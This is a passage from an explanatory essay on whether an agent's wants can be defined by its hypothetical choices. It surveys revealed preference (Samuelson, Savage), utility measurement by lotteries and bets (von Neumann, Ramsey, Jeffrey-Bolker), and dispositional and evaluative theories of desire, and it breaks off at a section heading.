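# Wants defined by what an agent would do, in ideal agents and in people

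## What does it mean to say that an agent wants what it would do?

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or ought to choose, among options when they may be unsure what each will lead to. Decision theorists attribute beliefs and wants to agents, so they need an account of what it means to want something. One widespread account, the hypothetical-choice model, refers only to choice. It holds that an agent wants A more than B exactly when it would choose A over B if offered both. For example, an agent that would take coffee if offered a choice of coffee or tea wants coffee more than tea, even if neither drink is available and nobody makes the offer.

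The model often comes with an agent that knows itself unusually well. A self-knowing agent is an idealised agent that is certain of its own beliefs and wants and can correctly predict what it would do in any situation one describes to it. Put the model and this agent together and there are three claims on the table:

1. To want coffee more than tea is to be disposed to take the coffee when both are on offer.
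2. The agent can correctly predict which of the two it would take.
3. So the agent can find out which it wants by predicting which it would take.

The last claim follows from the other two, but those two are independent of each other. A man may be sure he would take tea, yet reach for coffee whenever a tray arrives. If wants are dispositions to choose, he wants coffee and is wrong about what he wants. Another agent may predict its own acts without error. Someone who denies that wants are dispositions will say that this agent knows what it would do but may still wonder whether it wants to do it.

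The model also has two versions. On the defining version, an agent's wants consist entirely in the choices it would make, so "it wants coffee more" is shorthand for "it would take the coffee", much as "the cup is fragile" is shorthand for "the cup would break if you dropped it". On the revealing version, wanting is a further state of the agent that causes its choices and can be inferred from them. The two versions agree about every choice a self-knowing agent could face, but the difference matters when someone objects to the model. Suppose a critic describes an agent that wants the tea but takes the coffee every time out of fixed habit. On the defining version, this description makes no sense, so anyone who thinks it does make sense has a reason to reject the definition. On the revealing version, the agent's choices are misleading evidence of what it wants, and the strength of the objection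 depends on how common such cases are.

A complaint about circularity threatens the definition of wants by what an agent would do, but not the inference from acts to wants. The economist Irving Fisher held that each man acts as he desires, and a critic, Sweezy, called the principle circular because nobody can discover the desires except through the acts. Murray Rothbard, in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, replied that the concept of action includes having a motive, so an observer may assume that some desire lies behind an act and then infer from the act which desire it was. That reply succeeds only if the desire is distinct from the act, so it belongs to the version in which acts reveal wants rather than define them.

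What an agent would take either settles what it wants or is evidence for it, depending on the version. In both versions, the agent's prediction is only its way of finding out what it would take, and doesn't itself settle what it wants. A self-knowing agent never predicts wrongly, so we can loosely say it wants whatever it predicts it would choose. Saying the same of a fallible agent can give wrong answers, because it may mispredict its choice.

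### Options, credences and utilities

The tea drinker is certain to get tea, but most choices have less certain outcomes. Decision theorists use a few terms to describe these choices. An option is something the agent can do. An outcome is a possible result of an option, and its description must include everything the agent cares about. An option's outcome depends on circumstances the agent may not know. The agent's credence in a circumstance is its degree of belief that the circumstance holds, measured as a probability between 0 and 1. The utility of an outcome is a number that represents how strongly the agent wants that outcome relative to others. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Under the standard rule, the agent should choose an option with the highest expected utility.

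The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a mushroom that is either a delicious paddy straw or a poisonous death cap. The agent's credence that it is a paddy straw is 0.8. A satisfying meal has utility +1, death −100, and staying hungry −1. The expected utility of eating the mushroom is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, and the expected utility of leaving it alone is −1. So the agent leaves it, although it thinks the mushroom is probably a paddy straw. Its credence would have to exceed 99/101, or about 98 percent, for eating to have the higher expected utility.

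The utilities in the example are given, and deriving them from an agent's hypothetical choices takes a further construction. The example also shows that a choice reflects both wants and beliefs, which complicates the model. Someone who sees the agent leave the mushroom cannot tell from that alone whether it minds death a great deal or thinks the mushroom is probably a death cap. The textbook mentions a view that accommodates this, on which having certain beliefs and desires is, very roughly, acting in ways that would make sense in light of them. This view applies the defining version to beliefs and wants together, and it is easier to defend than a definition that tries to derive each want from a single choice.

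### Knowing what one wants and knowing what one will do

Knowing what one wants is different from knowing what one will do, though the two are easy to confuse. An agent may know that it wants coffee more than tea but not whether it will drink coffee this afternoon, because it does not know whether there will be any. It may also know that it will drink tea because there is nothing else in the house, and learn nothing from this about which drink it wants more. The prediction that matters for the model is which option the agent would take if it had only these two. An agent can make that prediction without knowing which drinks will be available this afternoon.

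A self-knowing agent must be certain of its own beliefs as well as good at predicting its behaviour. If it predicts that it would pick up the left-hand cup, the prediction bears on its taste in drinks only if it also knows which drink it believes the cup holds. On the revealing version, an agent could get even the conditional prediction right, from long acquaintance with its own habits, and still misjudge the want behind the choice. The idealisation rules this out by making the agent certain of its wants too.

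### From watching shoppers to asking oneself

No single text sets out the whole model. One of its sources is the programme that the American economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938 to infer consumers' preferences from their purchases. Many economists had by then rejected the notion of utility, or said they had, but in *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, Samuelson complained that even much of the most modern analysis still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed that if a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her purchase reveals a preference for the first. A consistency condition, which economists now call the weak axiom, requires that she never buy the second basket when she can afford the first, so long as her tastes stay the same. According to Econlib, Samuelson wanted to tell from a consumer's choices alone whether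 a change in prices had left the consumer better off. In a passage that Stanley Wong quotes, he wrote that his approach yielded a theory with "all the elements of the previous analysis".

Historians disagree about which version of the model this was. Cohen (1995), in *Samuelson's operationalist-descriptivist thesis*, describes Samuelson as showing how economists could redefine utility as revealed preference, which is the defining version. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that the usual picture of a young Samuelson determined to rid economics of utility is misleading, and that from about mid-1938 he favoured a theory that keeps utility but uses it only to rank outcomes. By 1950 Samuelson was saying that the weak axiom had taken him most of the way to new foundations for utility theory. If Moscati is right, "revealed" was an accurate word, and the defining version fits at most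 a short stretch of Samuelson's early work.

Either way, an observer does the inferring. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson noted that physicists find it useful to describe a ball rolling down a slope as if it were minimising a mathematical quantity, and he said that in much of his early work he had asked what a scientist gains from such descriptions. Someone observing a shopper may not know what else she could have bought, and has to assume that her tastes did not change between purchases. A hypothetical question avoids both problems, because the questioner fixes the options and can ask about any number of choices in one sitting.

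The statistician Leonard Savage wanted a theory that people could use to make their own choices. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) said that a person prefers one act to another if he would choose the first when he had to decide between only those two. Savage called this definition loose, because someone who is indifferent will also end up picking one. He proposed adding a small bonus to one of the acts. If the person is indifferent, he should choose whichever act has the bonus. Savage conceded that this begs the question to some extent, since the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus to the person. He still preferred it to letting the person settle the matter by introspection, which he found "especially objectionable".

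Early in his third chapter, Savage compared three ways of questioning a person to find out which of two events he considers more probable. The comparison can also be applied to wants. A man has taken a brown egg and a white egg from his icebox, and we want to know which he thinks is more likely to be good. The obvious method is to ask him. Savage doubted the value of asking, partly because many people doubt that "more probable to me" is a clear notion on its own, and partly because an opinion that showed itself only in words would have no bearing on how the man acts under uncertainty.

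The next method is to watch him choose. We offer him a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good, and promise to exchange both eggs for sound ones whatever happens, so that his choice doesn't affect his breakfast. Savage described such behaviour as "expressing, and giving meaning to, his judgment", which covers both the view that choices reveal a judgment and the view that they define it.

Watching what people choose takes a lot of effort, however, and it also runs into a problem in principle. Savage's example is a hot man who would like a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. If we offer him all three, he takes the swim. We can't then discover his preference between the shower and the beer by offering him those two, because he would be choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer, and he may feel differently about showers after a swim. One way around this,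 suggested by Savage's colleague W. Allen Wallis, is to have the man rank all three, draw two of them at random, and give him whichever of the two he ranked higher. This is a neat method, but it takes some trouble to set up for three options, let alone for everything a person might choose between.

That leaves asking him what he would do in a given situation, rather than how he feels. Savage regarded this method as a compromise between economy and rigour for predicting other people's behaviour. He thought it "just the right one" for the purpose he cared about most, which was testing one's own decisions for consistency, much as one uses logic to catch contradictions among one's beliefs. He meant his postulates chiefly as such tests, and spoke of using them "to police my own decisions".

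Savage said little more than that, but the rest of the reasoning is not hard to fill in. Someone who wants to check his choices against one another needs many to compare, including some he will never face, and in real life he faces them one at a time. Reports of how he feels would not help, because he is checking whether his choices fit together. He can also easily ask himself what he would choose. Savage's example is a businessman who wonders whether to buy a property before an election. He asks whether he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and finds that he would. He finds the same for the Democrat, so he buys. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, calls the method a kind of intellectual experiment and likens the general procedure to Samuelson's, except that the choices need not come from any record of real behaviour.

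The method depends on the quality of the answers, and Savage admitted that his own were imperfect. His postulates implied that he could determine his credence in a Democrat becoming the next president to any degree of accuracy, but he said he could do so only roughly. In a later chapter, which Giocoli quotes, he acknowledged cases in which he did not know his own mind well enough to act on such a number. He also reported that when he caught himself preferring one thing to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, he looked at the three preferences together and found that at least one of them was not a preference at all, "at any rate not any more". Questioning therefore sometimes changed Savage's answers, whereas a self-knowing agent's answers are already consistent and don't change when it is asked.

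### "I want to, but I won't"

If an agent's wants are defined by what it would do, it can't say "I want to, but I won't" without contradicting itself, as long as it uses "want" in that sense. Suppose it is free to eat a fourth slice of cake and correctly predicts that it will leave it. Then it would choose leaving the cake over eating it, so by this definition it wants to leave the cake more than it wants to eat it. Saying "I want to" would imply that it would eat the slice, which contradicts "I won't".

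The cake example comes from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, which uses it to warn about the word "desire". In everyday speech a desire can be an unreflective craving, and rational people often act against their cravings, as when they refuse a slice that would make them sick. Utility is meant to include everything that moves the agent, from bodily cravings to moral principles, so it already counts both the craving for cake and the prospect of feeling sick, which outweighed it. The agent can still report the craving. It can also truthfully say that it would eat the slice if the slice were harmless, but that is a want about a different pair of options. On the revealing version, the troublesome sentence is false whenever this agent says it, though not self-contradictory. People often say it and seem to mean it. Philosophers use the word akrasia for acting against what one judges best or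 says one wants most, but a self-knowing agent of this kind would never need the word to describe itself.

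## How do hypothetical choices show how strongly an agent wants something?

An agent that would take coffee over tea, and tea over water, wants the three drinks in that order. The order doesn't show whether it wants tea almost as much as coffee or only slightly more than water. In the early twentieth century, economists called ordinalists, including Vilfredo Pareto, argued that choices can never reveal more than the order. If they were right, utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for coffee, tea and water would be just as correct as 10, 1 and 0.

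That would make the expected-utility rule useless. In the mushroom example, the agent left the mushroom alone because death had a utility of −100. Changing death's utility to −2 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but eating then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4, so the agent should eat.

In 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey solved this problem by pointing out that an agent's choices under uncertainty reveal how strongly it wants things, as well as the order of its wants. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the mathematician John von Neumann later rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

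### Finding a number for tea

Von Neumann's method starts with any two outcomes that the agent doesn't want equally. We give coffee utility 1 and water utility 0, much as the Celsius scale sets the freezing point of water at 0 and its boiling point at 100. To place tea between them, we use lotteries, which give outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose the agent would choose a 0.9 chance of coffee, with water otherwise, over tea for certain, but would choose the tea if the chance of coffee were 0.6. We keep adjusting the chance until the agent would want the lottery and the tea equally. If this happens at 0.7, the lottery's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the utility of tea is also 0.7. A self-knowing agent can do the whole search in its head, since it can predict each of its choices.

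We can now predict choices we never asked about. If we offer the agent tea or an even chance of coffee or water, it will take the tea, because 0.7 is more than 0.5. This is a weak test, since an even chance of coffee is plainly worse than a 0.7 chance. For a better test, suppose the same method gives juice a utility of 0.5. Then the agent should take juice over a lottery with a 0.6 chance of tea and water otherwise, since that lottery has a utility of only 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

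The method also works for drinks outside the original range. If the agent is indifferent between coffee and an even chance of hot chocolate or water, hot chocolate must have utility 2. If it is indifferent between water and a lottery with a 0.8 chance of coffee and a 0.2 chance of sour milk, sour milk must have utility −4, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.

This method assumes that the agent follows the expected-utility rule, which may seem an odd way to answer people who think the rule makes no sense. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* replies that von Neumann applied the rule backwards, working out wants from choices instead of working out the best choice from beliefs and wants. Anyone who measures something unobservable has to assume some link between it and what they can observe. The method also assumes that the agent believes the stated chances. An agent that suspects us of rigging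 the lottery will demand more than a 0.7 chance of coffee, and we will wrongly conclude that it likes tea more than it does.

### The axioms and the scale

The method can fail. An agent might prefer tea to every lottery between coffee and water, however good the odds, and still prefer coffee to tea. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which conditions, or axioms, an agent's preferences must meet for the method to succeed. Most presentations list four:

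- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, it prefers coffee to water. The same goes for indifference.
- Continuity: if tea comes between coffee and water, then some lottery between coffee and water is better than tea and some other one is worse.
- Independence: if the agent wants coffee at least as much as tea, it wants a given chance of coffee, with juice otherwise, at least as much as the same chance of tea, with juice otherwise.

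*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a fifth axiom, reduction, which requires the agent to be indifferent between lotteries that give the same final chances of the same prizes, even if one of them takes several draws. In versions with four axioms, this is part of the definition of a lottery.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that expected utility ranks all the lotteries in the agent's order of preference. Any two such assignments differ at most in their zero point and unit.

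We chose 0 for water and 1 for coffee arbitrarily, and could have chosen 20 and 100. Tea would then get 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. Every utility and expected utility would be 80 times its old value plus 20, so all the predictions would stay the same. But once coffee and water have their numbers, the agent's indifference between tea and the 0.7 lottery determines tea's number.

This limits what we can say about strength. Tea has 70 percent of coffee's utility on one scale and 76 percent on the other, so it is meaningless to say that the agent wants tea 70 percent as much as coffee. But we can compare the gaps between drinks. The gap between water and tea is 0.7 on the first scale and 56 on the second, and the gap between tea and coffee is 0.3 on the first and 24 on the second, so the ratio is 7 to 3 on both. Getting tea instead of water therefore matters more than twice as much to the agent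 as getting coffee instead of tea. We can't compare these gaps with another agent's, because we chose that agent's zero and unit separately.

The axioms are stricter than they look, because they can require an agent to rank outcomes he has no way to reach. The textbook uses the philosopher John Broome's example of Maurice, who would choose Rome over the mountains because mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular. A natural defence is that staying at home after refusing the mountains is a different outcome from simply staying at home, because Maurice minds being a coward. This removes the circularity, but it creates an outcome that he can reach only by refusing the mountains. Completeness then requires him to rank that outcome against a trip to Rome, even when the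 mountains are not on offer.

### Measuring beliefs as well

Von Neumann's lotteries have known chances, but the mushroom picker doesn't know the chance that a mushroom is poisonous. Ramsey's method instead uses bets on ordinary propositions to measure credences and utilities together.

The method begins with a proposition that the agent doesn't care about, such as that the number of stars is even. One bet pays coffee if the number is even and water if it is odd, and a second bet pays the reverse. If the agent wants coffee more than water but is indifferent between the bets, it must think even and odd equally likely. We can then use the proposition like a fair coin toss. Suppose we set the utility of water at 0 and coffee at 1. If the agent is indifferent between juice and either bet, juice has utility 0.5. If it is indifferent between milk and a bet that pays juice if the number is even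 and water if it is odd, milk has utility 0.25. Further bets fill in more of the scale.

Now we can measure the agent's credence that it will rain tomorrow. Suppose the agent is indifferent between having juice for certain and a bet that pays coffee if it rains and milk if it doesn't. If p is its credence in rain, then

0.5 = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.25,

so p = 1/3. The calculation assumes that coffee is worth the same to the agent in any weather. If it enjoys coffee more on wet days, the bet is more attractive than we supposed and 1/3 is too high.

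Ramsey showed that if an agent's preferences meet eight axioms, they determine its credences exactly and its utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. Some of these axioms don't seem to be requirements of rationality. An agent can be rational even if it cares about every proposition it can think of, or if no outcome is exactly as good to it as a particular bet. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* gives a theorem without assuming that the agent is indifferent to some propositions.

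*Ramsey's Representation Theorem* sets out how Ramsey derived credences last, from degrees of preference, whereas Savage derived them before utilities. *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) describes Savage's model as a set of states of the world, a set of consequences, and acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every state. Savage first found out which events the agent considers more probable, by seeing which it would rather bet on for the same prize. To turn these comparisons into numbers, he assumed that the agent can divide the states into events as improbable as it likes. Flips of a fair coin would do this, since ten flips can come out in 1,024 equally likely sequences. If the agent would rather bet on rain than on getting one of 341 particular sequences, but would rather bet on getting one of 342 than on rain, its credence in rain is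 between 0.333 and 0.334. More flips would narrow this range. Once he had credences, Savage could derive utilities roughly as von Neumann did.

Few real decisions come with a supply of coins. *The Measurement of Belief* (Suppes 1974) describes a bread distributor who has to place his order the evening before and sells less when it rains. An order for 700 loaves earns him $21 in any weather, 800 earns $19 in rain and $24 otherwise, and 900 earns $17 in rain and $26.50 otherwise. If his utility equals his profit, he should order 900 loaves when his credence in rain is below 5/9, 800 when it is between 5/9 and 3/5, and 700 when it is above 3/5. Because he has only these three options, an order for 800 shows only that his credence is between about 0.56 and 0.60.

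Suppes thought this kind of result was enough for a theory of rational choice. He separated axioms of rationality, such as transitivity, from structural axioms, which require the world to contain enough things to choose between. Savage defended his division of the states by saying that the agent need only believe that some coin is fair for any number of flips. Suppes replied that a patient deciding whether to have major surgery gets no help from thinking about sequences of coin flips and isn't irrational for leaving them out. Without the structural axioms, however, Savage's remaining axioms don't guarantee that any utilities and credences fit the agent's preferences. Suppes proposed giving up exact credences and measuring upper and lower bounds instead.

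### What the theorems leave open

None of these theorems shows that the agent calculates anything. They assign the same utilities to an agent that multiplies utilities by probabilities before each choice and to one that follows a long list of fixed habits, if the two make the same choices. Tea's utility of 0.7 also doesn't cause the agent to take tea, just as a thermometer reading of 25 doesn't cause a room to be warm.

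The numbers may still measure something in the agent, as a thermometer measures the heat in a room. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, contrasts formalists, who treat utilities as a redescription of the agent's ranking, with realists, who regard the strength of a preference as a psychological fact that the ranking may reveal. This is close to the difference between the defining and revealing versions of the hypothetical-choice model. It also affects how much Suppes's complaint matters. If an agent fails the structural axioms, a formalist has to say that it has no unique utilities, while a realist can say that it has them but we lack the choices needed to prove it.

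The realist has a different problem, because the numbers depend on the rule we use to combine them. Suppose we give water the value 1, tea 5.01 (10 to the power 0.7) and coffee 10. To value a lottery, we raise each prize's value to the power of its probability and multiply the results. This ranks every lottery exactly as expected utility did. But the gap between water and tea is now 4.01 and the gap between tea and coffee is 4.99, so getting tea instead of water seems to matter less than getting coffee instead of tea. The theorem fixes the gaps, up to the choice of unit, only if we have already decided to take averages. Averaging is simpler, but that doesn't show that it captures how strongly the agent wants each drink. So when the textbook argues from the axioms to the expected-utility rule, it lists as a separate premise that the function is the agent's true utility function.

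The number for tea also depends on the agent's attitude to risk. An agent that hates uncertainty might give up tea only for at least a 0.9 chance of coffee, so its utility for tea would be 0.9, even if it likes the taste no better than before. This is acceptable if utility covers everything that motivates an agent, as it does in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. The textbook gives the example of a soldier who knowingly accepts a painful death to save her comrades. Her choice has high utility for her, though she expects no pleasure from it.

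### Choices nobody could face

Every method so far relies on choices that the agent will probably never face. Most of these choices are merely unusual, but Savage's proof requires some that are impossible. He ranked consequences using constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. So an agent wants coffee more than water if it prefers an act that yields coffee in every state over one that yields water in every state.

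A constant act has the same consequence in every state of the world. Suppes (1960), in *Some Open Problems in the Foundations of Subjective Probability*, applied this idea to Savage's own example of a man making an omelette. The man has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. Breaking a rotten egg into the bowl would ruin the omelette, and the corresponding constant act would ruin it even if the egg were fresh. Suppes called such acts "totally unrealizable", which is a little strong, because the man could ruin a good omelette in some other way. Gaifman and Liu have a better example. A traveller chooses to fly to a nearby city rather than take the train, but the airline cancels the flight. One possible consequence of choosing the plane was arriving by plane at a certain time, and the constant act would have to bring about this arrival even when the plane doesn't fly.

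For Suppes, this was a severe weakness in a theory that claimed to be about behaviour, since we can't observe anyone choosing an act that nobody can perform. He also rejected adding a random device, unconnected with the rest of the world, to supply the missing acts, because Savage wanted to extend the theory of rational choice to situations where it is unnatural to think about random devices.

One reply is that Savage meant his theory only for small worlds, which are simplified models of a decision. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, notes that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside them. In a small world, we can choose how to describe the consequences. If we say only whether the traveller arrives on time or late, and leave out how he travels, each consequence may be possible in every state. But an outcome's description must include everything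 the agent cares about, so if the traveller hates trains, it must include how he travels.

Shafer (1986) argues in *Savage Revisited* that people construct small worlds and, to some extent, the preferences and probabilities they assign within them. He sees an expected-utility analysis as an argument that compares a decision to a gambler's in a game of pure chance, and this comparison may or may not be convincing. Gaifman and Liu list him among the critics of constant acts, which have the same outcome in every state, and his comparison helps explain when such acts cause trouble. A casino can attach any prize to any number on a roulette wheel, so it can offer the same prize on all of them, but a traveller can't arrive on a flight that has been cancelled.

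The most useful reply is to repair Savage's theory, which Gaifman and Liu do by proving that it needs only two constant acts, provided that the agent isn't indifferent between them. Two might be enough because they supply a zero and a unit for measuring utility in every state, so we can compare an arrival by plane with gambles between those two outcomes in the states where the plane flies. The proof covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences, but this is a minor limitation, since real decisions rarely involve more. Gaifman and Liu object to making an agent weigh physical impossibilities as if they were everyday events, but not to ordinary hypothetical questions or to agents with unlimited powers of logic and calculation.

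### Welcome news instead of choices

Their repair doesn't deal with choices that are possible but would change the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent wants peace in Syria and wants to be able to play the piano. Von Neumann's method might ask whether it would prefer peace for certain or a lottery with a 1/4 chance of peace and a 3/4 chance of playing the piano. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, an agent that really faced this choice would have very different beliefs, including that its decision could bring about peace in Syria. Since utilities depend partly on beliefs, its choice might not reflect what it wants now.

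The textbook therefore distinguishes an agent's dispositions to choose from its present ranking of the options, and argues that the theorems of von Neumann and Ramsey derive utilities at best from the present ranking. This is awkward for the hypothetical-choice model, which defines wants by the dispositions. An agent that knows itself well can correctly predict what it would do if someone offered it peace in Syria, but the prediction may still misrepresent its present wants. We could instead ask what it would choose if it kept its present beliefs, but then we are imagining an agent that faces a choice without believing that it does. An offer of coffee or tea changes the agent's beliefs so little that we can ignore the difference.

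In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory of utility that doesn't depend on offering the agent choices. It assigns utilities to propositions, and we can think of a proposition's utility as how welcome the agent would find the news that it is true. An agent can welcome the news that it will rain tomorrow, or that a friend is happy, even though it can't choose either. On one common convention, a proposition the agent is already certain of has utility zero, so good news has positive utility and bad news has negative utility.

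Jeffrey's main rule says that when news leaves several possibilities open, its utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities given the news. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a picnic that could be in Alder Park, Buckeye Park or Cedar Park. Suppose the agent gives Alder utility 10 and Buckeye 4, wants Cedar least, and has credences of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.75 in the three. It then learns that the picnic won't be in Cedar Park. Given that news, Alder has a probability of 0.20/0.25 = 0.8 and Buckeye 0.2, so the news has utility 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. This makes it almost as welcome as hearing that the picnic will be in Alder Park. If we used the original credences, the utility would be only 2.2, and news would count for little just because it was unexpected.

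The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that derives these utilities and credences from an agent's ranking of news. The ranking usually determines them less fully than in Savage's theory. Suppose one agent thinks Alder and Cedar equally likely and gives them utilities of +1 and −1. Another has a credence of 3/4 in Alder and 1/4 in Cedar, with utilities of +2/3 and −2. Both prefer Alder, and both give a utility of zero to the news that it will be one or the other. Credences and utilities can be adjusted in the same way for any number of parks without changing the ranking. The ranking determines the credences only if there is no limit to how good or how bad news can be. Otherwise, a self-knowing agent can consult its own credences, but someone who knows only its ranking can't work them out.

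Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) argue in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* that a decision theory should represent every proposition the agent can entertain, including propositions about the agent itself, and should leave out events the agent considers impossible. Savage's constant acts break the second requirement whenever the agent knows it could never perform them. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory treats an agent's own acts as propositions like any others, so the agent can have credences about what it will do.

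But Jeffrey's approach weakens the link between wanting and choosing. An agent may want rain tomorrow even if there is no choice in which it would pick rain, so the hypothetical-choice model can't define that want without bringing back the strange offers. For the agent's own acts, the theory measures how welcome the news would be that the agent performs them. Evidential decision theorists hold that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, and causal decision theorists disagree. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* treats this dispute as a separate question, since the Jeffrey–Bolker framework can accommodate either rule.

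## Is wanting anything more than being disposed to choose?

On Jeffrey's theory, an agent can want rain even though it could never choose whether it rains, so there may be more to wanting than choosing. Philosophers of mind ask the same question, usually without assigning numbers to desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held view is that wanting something means being disposed to act to get it. This view is close to the hypothetical-choice model, and most objections to one apply to the other.

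### Dispositions to act

Janet wants a mango, but she has none at home and doesn't feel like going to the shop. She isn't trying to get one, so wanting can't be the same as trying. But she would get one if it were less trouble, and on the dispositional view, her want is that disposition.

Janet's beliefs matter as well. A woman with a stutter is disposed to do things that result in stuttering, but she doesn't want to stutter. Defenders of the view therefore say that wanting something is being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Janet will open the fridge if she thinks there is a mango inside, and visit a friend if she thinks the friend has one.

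Robert Stalnaker gave a well-known dispositional account of desire in 1984, which Stanley quotes in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*. To desire something, Stalnaker wrote, is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Each definition relies on the other, so we can't infer either a belief or a desire from an act alone. Stalnaker added a condition on belief alone. Under ideal conditions, we believe, for example, that it is raining only if it is raining, and because it is. This gives us a second way to work out what someone believes, and we can then use their acts to infer what they want.

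Michael Smith, another leading defender, used dispositions to explain how wants differ from beliefs. My belief that there is milk in the fridge tends to disappear when I look and see none, but if I want there to be milk in the fridge, the want tends to survive and disposes me to buy some.

The account so far covers wanting a thing, but not wanting one thing more than another. Richard Brandt's definition, which he developed from earlier work with Jaegwon Kim, helps with the comparison. Roughly, a person wants something if his tendency to perform an act would increase when it occurred to him that the act would help bring that thing about. A man on a diet feels more inclined to walk to the kitchen when he remembers the cake there, even if he stays in his chair. Such tendencies can compete, and we can use the hypothetical-choice model to determine which one the person would act on when there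 are only two options.

Dennis Stampe described a case in which the dispositional view seems to find a want where there is none. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and he gets so nervous about it that he becomes disposed to serve that way, though he doesn't want to double-fault. The dispositional view doesn't count this as a want, because he isn't disposed to do *whatever* he believes will produce a double fault. He would still keep his feet behind the baseline, knowing that stepping over it is also a fault. The hypothetical-choice model gets this case right too, since he would choose a good serve over a double fault if offered the choice.

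Graham Oddie uses a harder case. A demon puts a chip in a man's brain, so that whenever he believes he can turn on a radio within reach, he does. Oddie thinks the man has no reason to turn on radios, not even a weak one. We could again reply that the disposition is narrow, since the man may not bother to cross the room or ask a friend for help. But the demon could install a chip that makes him pursue the same result by any means he can think of. On the defining version of the model, he then wants the radios on. If we think he merely has a compulsion, we need to say what a want requires beyond this disposition.

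### Seeing something as good, or needing it

Oddie answers that the radios don't seem good to the man. The simplest theory of this kind is that wanting something is believing it is good. David Lewis argued that this conflicts with decision theory, and a small example shows how.

Suppose the strength of an agent's want for coffee always equals its credence that coffee would be good. It has a credence of 1/2 that it will get coffee and, independently, a credence of 1/2 that coffee would be good, so getting coffee has a utility of 1/2. It then learns that at least one of these is true. This rules out only the case in which it gets no coffee and coffee wouldn't be good. The three remaining cases are equally likely, and coffee would be good in two of them, so the agent's credence that coffee would be good rises to 2/3. But by Jeffrey's rule, the utility of getting coffee depends only on the two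 cases in which the agent gets coffee, and those are still equally likely. The utility therefore stays at 1/2 and no longer equals the credence.

Stampe and Oddie avoid Lewis's argument by treating a want as an appearance of goodness, which can differ from a belief, just as a stick in water can look bent to someone who knows it is straight. I may believe that a trip to the dentist is good even though it doesn't seem good to me, and then I don't want to go. This view fits the man with the chip, but it is harder to apply to animals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, rats seem to want to get away from cats, though it is doubtful that anything appears good to a rat.

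A more radical alternative is that wanting isn't a mental state at all. Hunter argues in *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting* that to want something is just to lack it and need it. On this view, a dry gear wants oil and a thirsty geranium wants water in the same sense that a person wants things. If Sarah is short of protein without knowing it, she wants protein but isn't disposed to get any. If she finds out and eats a steak, she is acting on her knowledge of the want, as she might act on any other fact.

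One objection is that people want ice cream they don't need. Hunter replies that everybody sometimes needs a little joy, and ice cream is one way to get it. But if needs are that flexible, it is hard to say which ones a person has without first asking what they would like. Hunter's view isn't really a rival to the hypothetical-choice model, though, because Hunter distinguishes wanting from preferring and says that decision theory is about preferring. Someone can think one umbrella is much better than another without wanting either. And Sarah's unnoticed need for protein doesn't help us predict what she will order for lunch.

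### One choice can come from different wants

The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks that choices can't define preferences, because choices always depend on beliefs too. In his example, Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead, although he would much rather live with her than die. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) defends his earlier verdict that revealed preference theory, the view that preferences are just patterns of choice, is "completely untenable".

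The problem doesn't depend on false beliefs. Suppose two commuters each carry an umbrella. For the first, getting wet is 3 times as bad as carrying the umbrella, and her credence in rain is 1/2. For the second, getting wet is 30 times as bad, and his credence in rain is 1/20. For both, leaving the umbrella at home is 1.5 times as bad in expectation as carrying it, so they make the same choice for very different reasons.

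We can tell the commuters apart by asking whether they would rather get soaked once for certain or carry an umbrella on ten dry days. If the nuisance of carrying it simply adds up, the first commuter would choose to get soaked and the second would choose to carry the umbrella. Ramsey's method works on the same principle, but it assumes that the agent understands and believes our offers.

Thoma (2020) accepts this assumption in *In defence of revealed preference theory* but argues that it does little damage to the theory. She holds that arguments like Hausman's show only that we need to mention mental states when we describe an agent's options. We can still define preference by what the agent chooses among those options. Romeo believes he is choosing between death and a life without Juliet, and his choice correctly shows which of those he prefers. It doesn't show how he ranks a life with her,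 because he doesn't think he can have one.

This seems right for a self-knowing agent, which knows what it believes about each option. It does mean that wants can't be derived from behaviour alone, but Stalnaker had already accepted this by defining wants and beliefs together.

### Choosing out of duty

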